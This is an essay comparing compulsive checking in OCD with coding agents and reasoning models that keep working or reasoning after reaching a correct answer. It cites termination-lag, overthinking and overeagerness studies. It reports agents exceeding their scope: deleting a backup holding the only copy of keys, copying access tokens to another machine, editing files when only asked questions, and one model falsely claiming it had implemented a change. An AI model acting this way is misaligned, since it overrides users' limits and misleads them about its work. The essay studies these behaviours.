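The comparison with patients involved eight checkers, seven washers and eight controls. The warning affected all three groups similarly. During the 90 seconds, the controls checked for about 60 seconds, the washers for 66 and the checkers for 80. Afterwards the washers and controls were calm and very confident that they had made no mistakes, while the checkers were still activated and unsure. Checking had helped them no more than sitting still had helped people without OCD. When everyone could check again for as long as they liked, the checkers took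 another 61 seconds and the controls 25.

Together, the two studies support the idea of a fault specific to one domain, but the second study's groups were tiny. The checkers also had more severe OCD overall than the washers, which might explain why checking failed to calm them.

The pill task also raises a difficulty for the theory. Szechtman and Woody assume that nothing in the world can signal safety, but the checkers in this task stayed unsure even with a correct pillbox in front of them. So a lack of outside evidence cannot be the whole problem, and better evidence may not be enough to make such a person stop.

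### Blocking the feeling

If a missing feeling causes compulsive washing, removing that feeling from healthy people should make them wash for longer. Woody and colleagues tried to remove it with hypnosis. They first planned to create a sense of danger with wet dirt and a warning about bacteria, but volunteers did not believe that a university hospital would put them at risk, so the team used imagined contamination instead.

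The experiment had 149 participants, of whom 91 responded strongly to hypnosis and 58 hardly responded at all. After the hypnotic induction, some participants imagined touching something disgusting, such as vomit or dirty toilet water, while the rest imagined something relaxing. The experimenter then told some people in each group that washing would bring little or no satisfaction, and the others that it would feel as satisfying as usual. Everyone then washed their hands.

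Blocking satisfaction prolonged washing, by about 20 seconds, only in people who responded strongly to hypnosis and had imagined contamination. If participants had merely taken the instruction as a hint to keep washing, those who had imagined relaxing should have washed longer too.

The analysis left out three people who washed for four to five minutes, when the next longest time was 72 seconds. All three had imagined contamination and heard the suggestion that washing would not satisfy them. They looked anxious as they washed, and the experimenter had to stop two of them. These cases look most like real compulsions, but one of the three hardly responded to hypnosis, so the suggestion should not have affected that person.

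The experiment shows that weakening a feeling of satisfaction can make someone without OCD continue a precaution for longer, but it does not establish that patients with OCD wash because they lack that feeling.

### Acts after the functional end

Laboratory washing lasts a minute or two, whereas rituals at home can be long and elaborate. For *Manifestation of Incompleteness in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder (OCD) as Reduced Functionality* (2011), Zor, Szechtman and colleagues filmed 30 patients performing 39 of their usual rituals, which included locking doors, making tea and folding towels. For each ritual, they also filmed a healthy person of similar age and the same gender and nationality doing the same task.

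The researchers listed every act in each pair of films and called an act functional if both people did it and non-functional if only one did. In one pair, both people spat into the sink after brushing their teeth, but only the patient spat towards the mirror. The functional end comes when a person has done every functional act at least once, and everything after it is the tail. The same division could apply to a coding agent that keeps verifying a correct fix.

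One patient's ritual was parking a car. A healthy person needed ten acts to do this and repeated none of them. The patient performed 63 acts. Of these, 22 were the ten necessary acts, done about twice each, and 41 were seven unnecessary acts, done nearly six times each. The patient kept going after the task was complete.

Across the whole sample, 30 of the 39 rituals had a tail, compared with 16 of the 39 control sequences. Where there was a tail, its median length was 12 acts for patients and two for controls. A short tail is therefore fairly normal. The patients' tails averaged about 12 non-functional acts and three functional ones, while the controls' tails were more evenly mixed.

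Zor and colleagues used these results to test a rival explanation of OCD. Some psychologists think that patients feel too responsible for preventing harm, or feel that they must do things perfectly. Zor and colleagues reasoned that such people would do more of what the task requires, such as extra rinsing and drying. People without a stop signal would carry on after finishing the task, and their extra acts would not necessarily serve it. The films seemed to fit the missing-signal explanation better.

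The test is weaker than it looks, because the label "non-functional" depends on what one control participant did. If a patient tries the handle after locking a door and the control does not, the act counts as non-functional, even though a perfectionist might consider it essential.

A missing signal at the end of a task also does not obviously explain the nine rituals without a tail. They were not significantly shorter than the others, and they contained an average of 37 non-functional acts before the functional end, compared with 18 in the rituals with tails. Zor and colleagues suggest that patients perform these acts to relieve a feeling of incompleteness, which could arise before the task is over.

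### Starting, believing and deciding

Szechtman is an author of all four of these studies, so outside views matter. Taylor, McKay and Abramowitz (2005), in *Is Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder a Disturbance of Security Motivation?*, argued that OCD is a problem of starting. They also doubted that one mechanism could explain such varied symptoms and considered obsessions more fundamental than compulsions.

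The two sides can explain the same evening of checking differently. Woody and Szechtman discuss a person who checked some equipment carefully, then went back to check it again on foot, then by bus, and finally by taxi. The return trips could be three new episodes or one that never properly ended. They suggest looking at the intervals between checks. The problem is probably in stopping if the person stays uneasy throughout, and more likely in starting if the worry disappears for long periods and then returns. They also concede that their theory fits checking best, hoarding less well and musical obsessions hardly at all.

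Even if the problem is one of stopping, the washing experiments do not identify which part has failed, because activation would stay high after 30 seconds of washing in each of three cases. The patients may not register that they have become cleaner (a faulty sensor). They may demand more cleanliness than other people (a stricter criterion). Or they may register that they have done enough but still feel the motive to wash (a broken link).

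*Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control* (Rigoux, Stephan and Petzschner, 2024) used a computer simulation to compare several beliefs that could produce this result. Simulated cooks repeatedly chose whether to wash their hands, check them or start cooking. Cooking with dirty hands would make the guests ill. The study varied the facts of each cook's world and the cook's beliefs about them, then compared 5,000 cooks who washed or checked compulsively with 5,000 who did not.

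The two groups of cooks differed most clearly in how well they thought washing worked. On average, compulsive cooks underestimated by 37 percentage points the chance that a wash would clean dirty hands, compared with 4 points for the others. Compulsive cooks also tended to exaggerate how bad it would be if guests fell ill, but the difference between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. When the researchers distorted one belief at a time, compulsions grew worse with doubt about washing but not with exaggerated fear of illness.

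The arithmetic of washing shows why such doubt leads to repetition. Suppose a cook thinks there is a probability $d$ that their hands are dirty, and a probability $p$ that one wash will clean dirty hands. Leaving out any checks, the cook's estimate after $n$ washes is

$$d_n = d(1-p)^n$$

In an invented example, the cook starts with an 80% chance of having dirty hands and is willing to cook once that chance is below 10%. If the cook believes each wash has a 90% chance of working, one wash is enough. At 53% it takes three washes, and at 20% it takes ten. A cook who thought washing was useless would have no reason to wash, so this kind of compulsion requires some remaining belief that the precaution works.

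The simulation reproduces much of what Hinds and colleagues found in washers, without assuming any special feeling of knowing. A cook can have ordinary alarm, gain little reassurance from one wash and make up for it by washing more. The model describes how such beliefs could cause compulsions, but it contains no data from patients. *A Psychophysical Window onto the Subjective Experience of Compulsion* cites earlier descriptions of patient groups who report no more distorted beliefs than healthy people, which is a problem for any account that relies on beliefs alone.

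People with OCD might also need more evidence before they can make any decision. *Active information sampling in health and disease* reports that many studies find they gather more information than other people, especially when the penalty for doing so is small, although several others do not find this. In *Indecision and recency-weighted evidence integration in non-clinical and clinical settings*, del Río, Trudel and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in data from 5,237 people who played a phone game. Players uncovered gems on a grid of 25 squares and could stop at any time to say which of two kinds was more common.

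Players with more obsessive-compulsive symptoms uncovered slightly more gems (the correlation was only 0.04) and were no more accurate. Like most people, they became readier to decide as a search went on, and they showed no general reluctance to decide. But evidence, particularly the newest gem, had less effect on their decision to stop. Most players gave the newest gem extra weight, even though all the earlier ones were still visible. That extra weight is a bias, so having less of it is not obviously a defect.

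The same weaker response to new evidence appeared in a laboratory study of 105 people, some with OCD or generalised anxiety disorder. Among 27 patients with OCD, those with more severe obsessions gave less weight to new evidence (correlation −0.48). People with more symptoms did not take longer to decide in this version, perhaps because the game tightly limited the number of draws. Brain recordings also showed a weaker response to new evidence near the middle of the frontal lobes.

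These findings suggest that each new piece of evidence does less to bring people with more symptoms to a decision, not simply that they set a higher standard of proof. Washing that brings little reassurance is similar, but the evidence here concerned gems, which carry no threat of germs or fatal mistakes. Either people with more symptoms have a weak general tendency of this kind alongside the stronger fault in washing or checking, or the fault is less specific than the two studies by Hinds and colleagues suggest.

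### Habit

Another explanation is that compulsions are excessive habits. A cue can come to trigger a well-practised act even when the act no longer achieves anything. Zor and colleagues cite an experiment in which patients with OCD learned a computer task and then made many "slips of action", errors in which habit overrides a person's current goal.

Habit could explain why rituals include so many useless acts. The people in the filmed study had lived with OCD for an average of 26 years, long enough for almost any sequence to become automatic. But habit does not by itself explain why a wash that calmed other people left patients physically wary and unsatisfied. It may better explain how a ritual took its present form than why the person first needed to repeat it.

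### When checking creates doubt

Repetition can also reduce the confidence a person is trying to gain. In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*, van den Hout and Kindt (2003) had healthy volunteers turn on, turn off and then check three of the six rings on a virtual gas stove. The volunteers reported which rings they had checked, how confident they were in that memory, and how vivid and detailed it was. Half of them then kept operating and checking the stove for about 20 rounds, using different sets of rings, while the other half operated virtual light bulbs. At the end, both groups used the stove once more and answered the same questions.

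Both groups remembered accurately which rings they had checked. But those who had kept checking the stove were much less confident in their memories, which were also less vivid and detailed. Van den Hout and Kindt suggest that as a task becomes familiar, people pay less attention to what they see, so the latest check leaves a faint memory that they distrust.

Other laboratories have repeated the result many times. Van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues (2017), in *OCD-like checking in the lab*, combined 28 experiments with more than 1,600 participants. They found a large drop in confidence, about 0.9 standard deviations relative to the comparison groups, and a small drop in accuracy, about a third of a standard deviation, which most of the individual studies had not detected. So people who have checked many times are right to trust their memory slightly less, but their confidence falls much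 further than their accuracy.

This effect occurs in healthy people, so it does not require a prior fault in a stop signal. Someone who checks because they are unsure becomes less sure, which gives them a new reason to check. The effect does not explain why a person first checks so often, and Woody and Szechtman treat it as worsening an existing fault. Expressing doubt about a correct answer may also lead a language model to reason for longer, but its earlier checks usually remain in the text it has written. The model could still fail to use them, but it would not need to rely on a fading memory of whether it had checked.

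## Coding agents that keep working after the fix

Coding agents often keep checking long after they have fixed the bug, and the usual scoring method doesn't measure this. In SWE-bench, a family of benchmarks built from real software projects, an agent gets a description of a problem and a copy of the code, and edits the code to solve the problem. Tests that the agent never sees then check its final patch, the full set of its changes. An agent that submits a correct patch at step 10 scores the same as one that writes the patch at step 10 and submits it at step 50.

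Cim, Topcu and Kandemir (2026), in *Termination Lag*, measured those extra steps for five models.

### Finding the moment of the fix

In their study, a step is one pass through the agent loop. A program between the agent and the model saved a copy of the patch after every step. After the run, the researchers ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each distinct patch. The agent never received the results, so the measurement could not affect its behaviour.

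Let $F$ be the first step whose patch passes the hidden tests, and $S$ the step at which the agent stops. The termination lag is the number of steps between them, and dividing it by $S$ gives the share of the run that came after the fix:

$$\text{lag} = S - F, \qquad \text{share} = \frac{S - F}{S}$$

The lag corresponds to the tail of a filmed OCD ritual, except that tests locate the functional end instead of a second person's performance.

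Suppose an agent reads files for 11 steps. Its first edit, at step 12, fails the hidden tests, and its second, at step 20, passes them. The agent then runs some tests of its own, breaks the patch at step 30 while tidying the code, repairs it at step 33 and submits it at step 50. The lag is 50 − 20 = 30 steps, or 60% of the run, including the three steps when the patch was broken. Without the repair, the benchmark would have recorded an ordinary failure, although the agent had solved the task at step 20. Even an ideal agent would have a lag of about one step, because submitting the patch is a step.

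### How much work follows

Most of the results come from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 Python tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages. The table gives medians for runs that ended with a correct patch, except that the first figure for GPT-6 Luna also includes a few runs that later broke the patch. Each column's median is calculated separately, so the numbers in a row are not exactly consistent with each other.

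| Model | Tasks | Step of first correct patch | Lag in steps | Share of run after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Verified | 30 | 16 | 35% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Multilingual | 34 | 18 | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Verified | 38 | 57 | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2 | Multilingual | 50 | 56 | 54% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Verified | 9 | 10 | 54% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Verified | 9 | 6 | 36% |

A fifth model, Seed-OSS-36B, also kept working after the fix on the harder SWE-bench Pro, though it solved few of the tasks. The researchers ran all five models in OpenHands, a framework that supplies the tools and runs the agent loop. When they moved Qwen3-Coder to a simpler framework, its median lag on Verified was 12 steps, or 37% of the run, so OpenHands alone does not explain the lag.

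The share of a run that comes after the fix can mislead when comparing models. It was more than half of a typical successful run for both Claude Haiku 5.5 and Laguna, but that meant 10 steps for Haiku and 57 for Laguna on the same tasks. Haiku's share was high largely because it found the fix early. Later steps also tend to use more compute, because the model processes a longer history each time. On Verified, Laguna's input was 78% longer at the end of a typical run than at the fix.

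The agents spent 48–63% of their extra steps on checking, which included running tests, writing new ones and building the software. They spent another 15–29% on exploration, such as reading files and looking over the changes. Further edits to the source code made up only 2–6%, except for Seed-OSS, where they reached 19%. These figures come from the settings where the researchers sorted the steps by type, and they cover every model but Haiku.

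Even those few edits sometimes broke a correct patch. Among runs that reached a correct patch, 61–96% kept it correct to the end. In the worst case, Laguna on Multilingual, 31% broke the patch and then repaired it, and another 8% broke it and never repaired it. Across all settings, 1–8% of these runs ended with a broken patch. Laguna solved 48% of the Multilingual tasks. If it had stopped at its first correct patch each time, it would have solved about 52%, or roughly 12 more tasks. Qwen3-Coder on Verified would have solved only about two more tasks out of 500.

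### What the agent could have known

Some of the lag may not be overrun, because the agent can't see the hidden tests that show when the fix arrives. It has to judge its patch from the evidence it can gather. Cim and colleagues acknowledge that some checking is necessary, and they present the lag as the most that perfect stopping could save.

Their figures also show how much an agent should doubt its first edit. Qwen3-Coder reached a correct patch on about 44% of the 500 Verified tasks, and in 82% of those cases its first edit was already correct. Its first edit was therefore correct on only about 36% of all the tasks. That lower figure is the relevant one for deciding whether to stop, because the model could not identify in advance which tasks it would solve. The same arithmetic gives about 41% for Laguna on Verified and 25% on Multilingual. In the invented example of repeated checks near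 the start, another check was worthwhile whenever the chance of error was above about 8.5%. The chance of error in these agents' first edits was far higher.

If Laguna had always submitted its first edit, its success rate on Multilingual would have fallen from 48% to about 25%. (Some of those first edits were probably the opening part of a longer change and not mistakes, so an agent that finished its planned change before submitting would lose less.)

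Successful checks should then reduce the doubt, but how far depends on what they test. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examines 12 tasks that needed only a small change to one file, yet none of the study's 19 agents solved them. The best agents found the right file every time, and their patches passed the agents' own tests, but in ten cases they had made the change in the wrong part of the program's design. One bug in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, doubled a figure's resolution every time a user saved and reloaded it. The best agent spent 61 steps on it and edited four files that control the display, whereas the correct fix was three lines in the code that saves the figure. The agent's tests were its sensor for whether the bug was fixed, and they were at fault, so running them again would not have revealed the mistake and could only have made the agent more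 confident in a wrong answer.

Across whole runs, though, agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation tended to solve more tasks (rank correlation 0.50), according to Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 runs on the Verified tasks. One agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 spent 39% of its steps on validation and solved 79% of the tasks, while GPT-4 in another framework spent 13% and solved 23%. But an agent built on ByteDance's Doubao model did almost no validation and still solved 78%.

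With only 19 agents, the correlation may largely reflect differences between the underlying models. A newer model may write better code and also check more, without the checking causing its success. The measure also covers the whole run, including checks on patches that were still wrong, when there is the most to find. The correlation therefore supports checking in general, but it is little evidence about whether a tenth check helps when a patch has already passed nine.

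Run length is an even less reliable guide to waste. Every agent in the study took longer when it failed than when it succeeded, by 14% to 112%, but difficult tasks take longer and also fail more often. When Mehtiyev and Assunção compared different agents on the same task, the successful agents took more steps on average than the unsuccessful ones (44.0 against 39.6).

Checking that does not respond to doubt would be better evidence of overrun, and there are hints of it. In the six agents that Mehtiyev and Assunção examined more closely, the share of steps spent on validation hardly changed with patch size, staying at 35–37% for strong agents and 12–19% for weak ones. Patch size is only a rough guide to how uncertain an agent should be, but an agent that checked in response to doubt would probably adjust somewhat. Qwen3-Coder's lag in OpenHands also had a fairly regular upper end. Its median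 on Verified was 16 steps, and nine in ten successful runs had a lag of 22 or less. That looks more like a closing routine than a search that continues until the agent settles a particular doubt.

As a rough estimate, if verification took its average share of a median lag, GPT-6 Luna made about three checks after the fix and Laguna about 34 on the same tasks. Three checks are easy to justify for an agent that cannot see the hidden tests, but 34 are harder to justify unless each one tested something new. Cim and colleagues sorted the steps by type, not by whether they gave the agent new information, so we cannot tell from their data whether the checks were justified. A stricter measure would start counting when the agent's own evidence first justified stopping. They do cite another 2026 study in which some successful runs kept exploring after the agent had verified its fix, which is overrun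 by any definition. They also cite one in which prompts that asked for certainty led to extra verification, so a user's prompt can make the stopping criterion too strict.

### Checks that crowd out the work

Checking its work can also keep an agent from finishing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "unproductive self-verification" among the model's weaknesses. In several tests, the model built an elaborate system of checks before it had any results to check, spent hours debugging that system, and ran out of time.

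One test gave a model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would bind to GDF-8, a protein that regulates muscle, but not to the nearly identical GDF-11. Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, delivered all 30 designs in ranked order. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. One run delivered 17 unranked designs after dropping the requirement to avoid GDF-11 partway through. The other delivered nothing and was silent for its last eight hours. Anthropic reports that the model repeatedly got stuck in loops of checking its own work when it should have been producing designs.

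These failures can be recognized without hindsight, since no hidden test is needed to see that an empty submission is unfinished. Termination lag is undefined for them, because a run that never reaches a correct result has no $F$. In these runs, the agent checks too much and also fails to complete the task.

Two runs of an early version are weak evidence, however. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, objects that no sensible user would let a model idle for eight hours, and suspects that Anthropic had set the model's effort level too high. Effort is a setting that controls how much work the model puts into a request, and the two runs used the "high" and "max" levels. Anthropic staff partly support this objection, reporting that the model kept reconsidering its answers and rechecking ones it had already verified, especially at higher effort. If so, when the model stopped depended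 partly on a setting that the user could have turned down. But some outside testers complained that the model did less than they had asked, so turning down the effort might replace one error with the other.

### More than the user asked for

An agent can also overrun by taking on a larger job than it was given, and extra checking can lead to this. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a reviewer model raises possible problems with a planned change, and a critic model can reject them. One task was to add a single option to a part of Astropy, a software library for astronomy. Without the reviewer, the agent wrote a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. When the reviewer was included, it raised the question "what if the user calls read() separately?", and the critic did not reject it as irrelevant. The agent added code for that case and removed a setting that other code relied on, and its 32-line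 patch failed.

Two studies of ordinary use suggest that agents go beyond the request fairly often, though in a minority of sessions. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify about 42,900 runs of a coding agent at Meta and found unrequested changes in 6.6% of them. The rate was 5.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 6.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team required its classifiers to be right in at least 80% of the cases they flagged, so the true rate could be somewhat different.

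Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched 20,574 sessions for occasions when developers objected to what an agent had done. They found 16,118, and in 10.2% of them the agent had gone beyond the scope of the request. That is about 1,640 occasions, so at most 8% of the sessions contained one. The count leaves out extra work that developers deleted without objecting, never noticed or were happy to keep.

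Some agents show much higher rates in benchmarks that test for such behaviour. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), agents created unrequested test or draft files in up to 10% of runs on coding tasks and up to 79% on system tasks. When the task was to manage files, they modified unrelated ones in up to 21.5% of cases. Some of the unrequested files may be left over from the same checking that lengthens runs.

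An agent may even start work when nobody has asked for any. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions off partway through, then continued each one with a language model playing a user who asked only "how" or "why" questions. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 edited files in 31 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When the simulated user asked DeepSeek how feasible a change was, it replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally."

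The model that judged these sessions counted any edit, even to a comment or a document. A human reviewer checked ten of its verdicts and disagreed with three for that reason, which led to an estimate that a person would accept only about 55% of the flagged cases as real overreach. The sample is small, but it suggests that the rate of changes to working code is well below the headline figures.

Model developers report similar behaviour. Lim and Neo cite OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, which describes a user who asked an agent only to keep a job running. When it stalled, the agent copied access tokens to another computer to restart the job. They also report that Moonshot suspects Kimi K3's "excessive proactiveness" comes from training on long tasks. That would make sense if the training rewarded finished work without penalising unrequested extras, but it is an untested guess.

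### Telling the agent where the job ends

A vague request can leave an agent without a criterion for when to stop. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents 500 harmless tasks in which an agent could easily do too much. One task is to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of some passwords and keys. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five files when running Claude Sonnet 4.6. A test that checked only whether the folder had been tidied would have counted this as a success.

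How often agents acted outside the scope of the task depended heavily on the framework. They did so at least once in 5.4–27.7% of runs in three frameworks that let them proceed freely, but in only 0.2–4.5% in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate was 27.7% in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands. The restraint did not seem to keep agents from doing their work. They completed about 75% of tasks in OpenHands and 70–74% in the other frameworks, although some OpenHands runs timed out and Qu and colleagues excluded these from their rates. Cim and colleagues found long lags in OpenHands with other models, so a framework that keeps an agent within its task may still do little to make it stop promptly.

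Stating the limits of the task can also help. On 76 paired tasks in Claude Code, Qu and colleagues removed only a paragraph describing what the agent had permission to do. The share of runs with out-of-scope actions rose from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But this was a small pilot on hand-picked tasks, and they treat the result as an upper bound on the effect. In the larger benchmark, where several other features of the tasks varied, the difference for GLM-4.6 was 2.6 percentage points.

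*Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) found a stronger effect. Claude Code made out-of-scope changes in 13 of 128 tasks, OpenAI's Codex in 54 and Qwen Code in 24. When the researchers reran the tasks with a statement of scope added to each request, none of the agents made out-of-scope changes. The agents could evidently keep within a stated limit, which suggests that the problem was more a missing criterion in the original requests than a failure to act on their own judgement.

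The statements also made the final results more accurate. The share of results that matched the reference answer rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. For Qwen Code it rose only from 21% to 49%, because the agent often left the task incomplete after the permission system blocked it from writing to its own memory files.

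## Reasoning past the answer, and training a model to stop

Language models can also go on too long within a single reply, before they take any action. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and one hard problem can take thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Overthinking is reasoning that continues after the model first reaches its answer. A coding agent that keeps working after a fix can at least run another test and learn something new, but a model that is only reasoning gets no new evidence.

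### Stopping as a prediction

At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the program running it picks one based on those probabilities. One token marks the end of the reasoning, and once the program picks it, the model begins its answer. The model predicts this marker from the preceding text, as it does any other token, so it needs no separate mechanism for stopping. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022) describes a similar end-of-sequence token as a common way for a language model to end any text.

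Let $h_t$ be the probability of the marker at position $t$, given that the reasoning has got that far. The chance that the reasoning ends exactly at position $n$ is

$$p_n = h_n \prod_{t=1}^{n-1} (1 - h_t)$$

If the marker had a constant 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing at each token, the reasoning would average 1,000 tokens, and at 1 in 2,000 it would average 2,000. Real probabilities vary with the text, but the example shows how a tiny change in one prediction can double the length.

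Researchers had built networks with an explicit halting signal years earlier. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016), Alex Graves let a network spend several rounds of computation on each item of its input. After each round the network produces a halting value $h_i$ between 0 and 1, and it moves on at the first round $N$ where the values add up to almost 1:

$$N = \min\Big\{ n : \sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i \ge 1 - \varepsilon \Big\}$$

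Here $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that lets the network stop after a single round. The output is an average over the rounds, weighted by their halting values, except that the last round gets the remaining weight. Training adds a penalty that grows with the number of rounds, and Graves found the method quite sensitive to the size of that penalty.

*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) treats the halting value as a true probability of stopping now, so the formula for $p_n$ applies to it directly. Suppose the values in the first three rounds are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8. The network stops after the first round with probability 0.1, after the second with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and after the third with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504. It goes on to a fourth round in the remaining 12.6% of cases. Training minimises

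$$\sum_n p_n \, L_n + \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, g)$$

where $L_n$ is the error of the answer available at round $n$. The second term, with weight $\beta$, grows as the stopping probabilities depart from a reference pattern $g$ with a chosen average length. PonderNet thus learns from the answer at every possible stopping point. Training for a reasoning model usually scores a single answer, given wherever the model happened to stop.

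### How much comes after the answer

*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) found that 41–52% of reasoning tokens in five models came after the model had reached its final answer, whether or not that answer was right.

In a later paper, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at accuracy instead. They cut each piece of reasoning about every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut. On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after the earliest cut with the highest accuracy. The share ranged from 41.1% for GPT-OSS-20B to 74.4% for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking.

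Like the termination lag of coding agents, both figures depend on hindsight and give the most that perfect stopping could save. They also vary by task. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models Through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about networks, such as how many London streets lie within a given number of junctions of a particular street. On every such task, QwQ-32B's first correct answer came, on average, at least 88% of the way through its response, so overthinking made up at most 12% of the response on average. These problems take many small steps in the right order, so a model may have little chance of reaching the answer early.

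Zhang and colleagues found the excess elsewhere, in the model's frequent checks on its own work. In most cases, fewer than 30% of the checks found an error. That rate alone does not make them wasteful, since in the invented example of repeated checks near the start, a check was worth making even if it had only about a 4% chance of finding a real error. The stronger evidence of waste is that most of the checks restated earlier steps or added irrelevant material.

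### When more reasoning loses the answer

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) divides overthinking into two kinds. Verbose overthinking wastes tokens but leaves a correct answer unchanged. In harmful overthinking, the model reaches a correct answer, then keeps reasoning and ends with a wrong one.

To detect it, they cut the reasoning after every line and added a phrase that made the model answer at once. Qwen3 lost a correct answer on 22.1% of questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and on 33.3% of problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition. The rates for InternS1 were 20.3% and 33.3%. There was also heavy verbose overthinking. On AIME, Qwen3 wrote an average of 372 lines, but it could have stopped at its first correct answer after about 30.

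Other measurements are far lower. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) tested a small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on competition problems from MATH-500. They found 379 points in its reasoning where it would have answered correctly if stopped, and had it continue four times from each. All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of these points, and accuracy across all 379 fell by an average of 3.6 percentage points. In a larger set of 2,936 runs, 3.4% reached a correct answer early and finished with a wrong one. A few problems caused many of these losses.

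A separate study, *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026), found a very similar result. The researchers used another language model to help sort the same model's errors on MATH-500. In 19 of 500 problems (3.8%), the model's reasoning contained the correct solution, but the model then abandoned it.

Part of the gap probably comes from how often the researchers tested the model's answer. A model guessing among four options will eventually hit the right one, and a test after every line will detect it. Zhou and colleagues tested every 512 tokens. When they halved the interval on a matched set of 240 runs, the number of lost answers rose from five to seven. But lucky guesses cannot explain everything. On questions with images, Caldarella and colleagues found more harmful overthinking when the model had to produce its own answer (24%)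 than when it chose from a list (11%), where guessing is easier.

The risk of reasoning past a correct answer also depends on the subject. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correct answer was followed by a wrong one later in the same reasoning. Across five models, the rate was 1.6–5.2% on MATH-500 but 6.0–19.5% on GPQA. It was 0.8–9.6% on AIME 2026, well below the 33% that Caldarella and colleagues report for the previous year's problems. A model that answers twice will sometimes change its answer by chance, but in a further test on selected models, correct answers turned wrong more often than chance alone predicted.

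Guan and colleagues report a similar contrast, with accuracy falling from its peak by 1.8 points on MATH-500 and 17.0 points on GPQA. Their method exaggerates the drop, because the highest of many noisy measurements is partly luck. If a model had an even chance of answering a question correctly at each of 32 cuts, and its accuracy at each cut were estimated from 16 answers, accuracy would typically appear to fall by about 25 points from the best cut to the last.

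Graphs of accuracy against reasoning length can also mislead when correct runs finish first and leave the group being measured. If three of four runs have the right answer and two of those three finish, accuracy among the runs still going falls from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. Zhou and colleagues separated this effect from real changes in accuracy. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among unfinished runs of the 1.5B model fell by 8.3 points, even though the runs that continued improved by 8.5 points. The whole decline came from correct runs finishing early.

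On mathematics, overthinking mainly wastes tokens. Zhou and colleagues calculate that stopping each run at its best checkpoint would raise accuracy by only about two points but would save 39% of the tokens.

### A correct solution that does not end the search

In *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight* (2025), Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif gave three models AIME 2024 problems and inserted a full correct solution into each model's reasoning. They worded the solution as if the model had written it, then let the model continue. The models often generated long stretches of further reasoning, expressed doubt about the solution or discarded it. In one case, a model settled on the correct answer, 315, nearly 3,000 tokens after the solution had appeared, and gave the time it had left as a reason.

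The model had no way to know that the inserted text was correct, so this may not be a failure to recognise when the work is complete, although it looks like one. Most of the insertions also began with "Alternatively", which presents what follows as one more possibility.

Zhou and colleagues ran nearly the opposite experiment. At 90 points where the 1.5B model had the right answer, they inserted a sentence with a claim of error and a wrong answer. The model was then right 32.2% of the time if it had to answer immediately and 93.6% of the time if it could continue reasoning, compared with 94.4% without the insertion. Reconsidering a stated answer therefore gives some protection against error, which a model would lose if it stopped at every confident statement.

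### What training rewards

Many reasoning models learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program scores each one, often only for a correct final answer in the right format. Each attempt's advantage is its score compared with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

If two of four attempts are correct, the correct ones have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Training then makes every token in a correct attempt more likely and every token in a wrong one less likely. If a correct attempt reaches its answer after 2,000 tokens and then uses 3,000 more on needless checks, the tokens in those checks get the same credit as the tokens that led to the answer.

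Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, argue that this shared credit causes overthinking. Training also makes the extra text in wrong attempts less likely, so needless checking grows only if it is more common in correct attempts. Wei and colleagues found that, at the start of training, correct attempts repeated their answers slightly more often than wrong attempts at the same problem. As they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, its accuracy rose and it used more checking words, both before and after it reached the answer.

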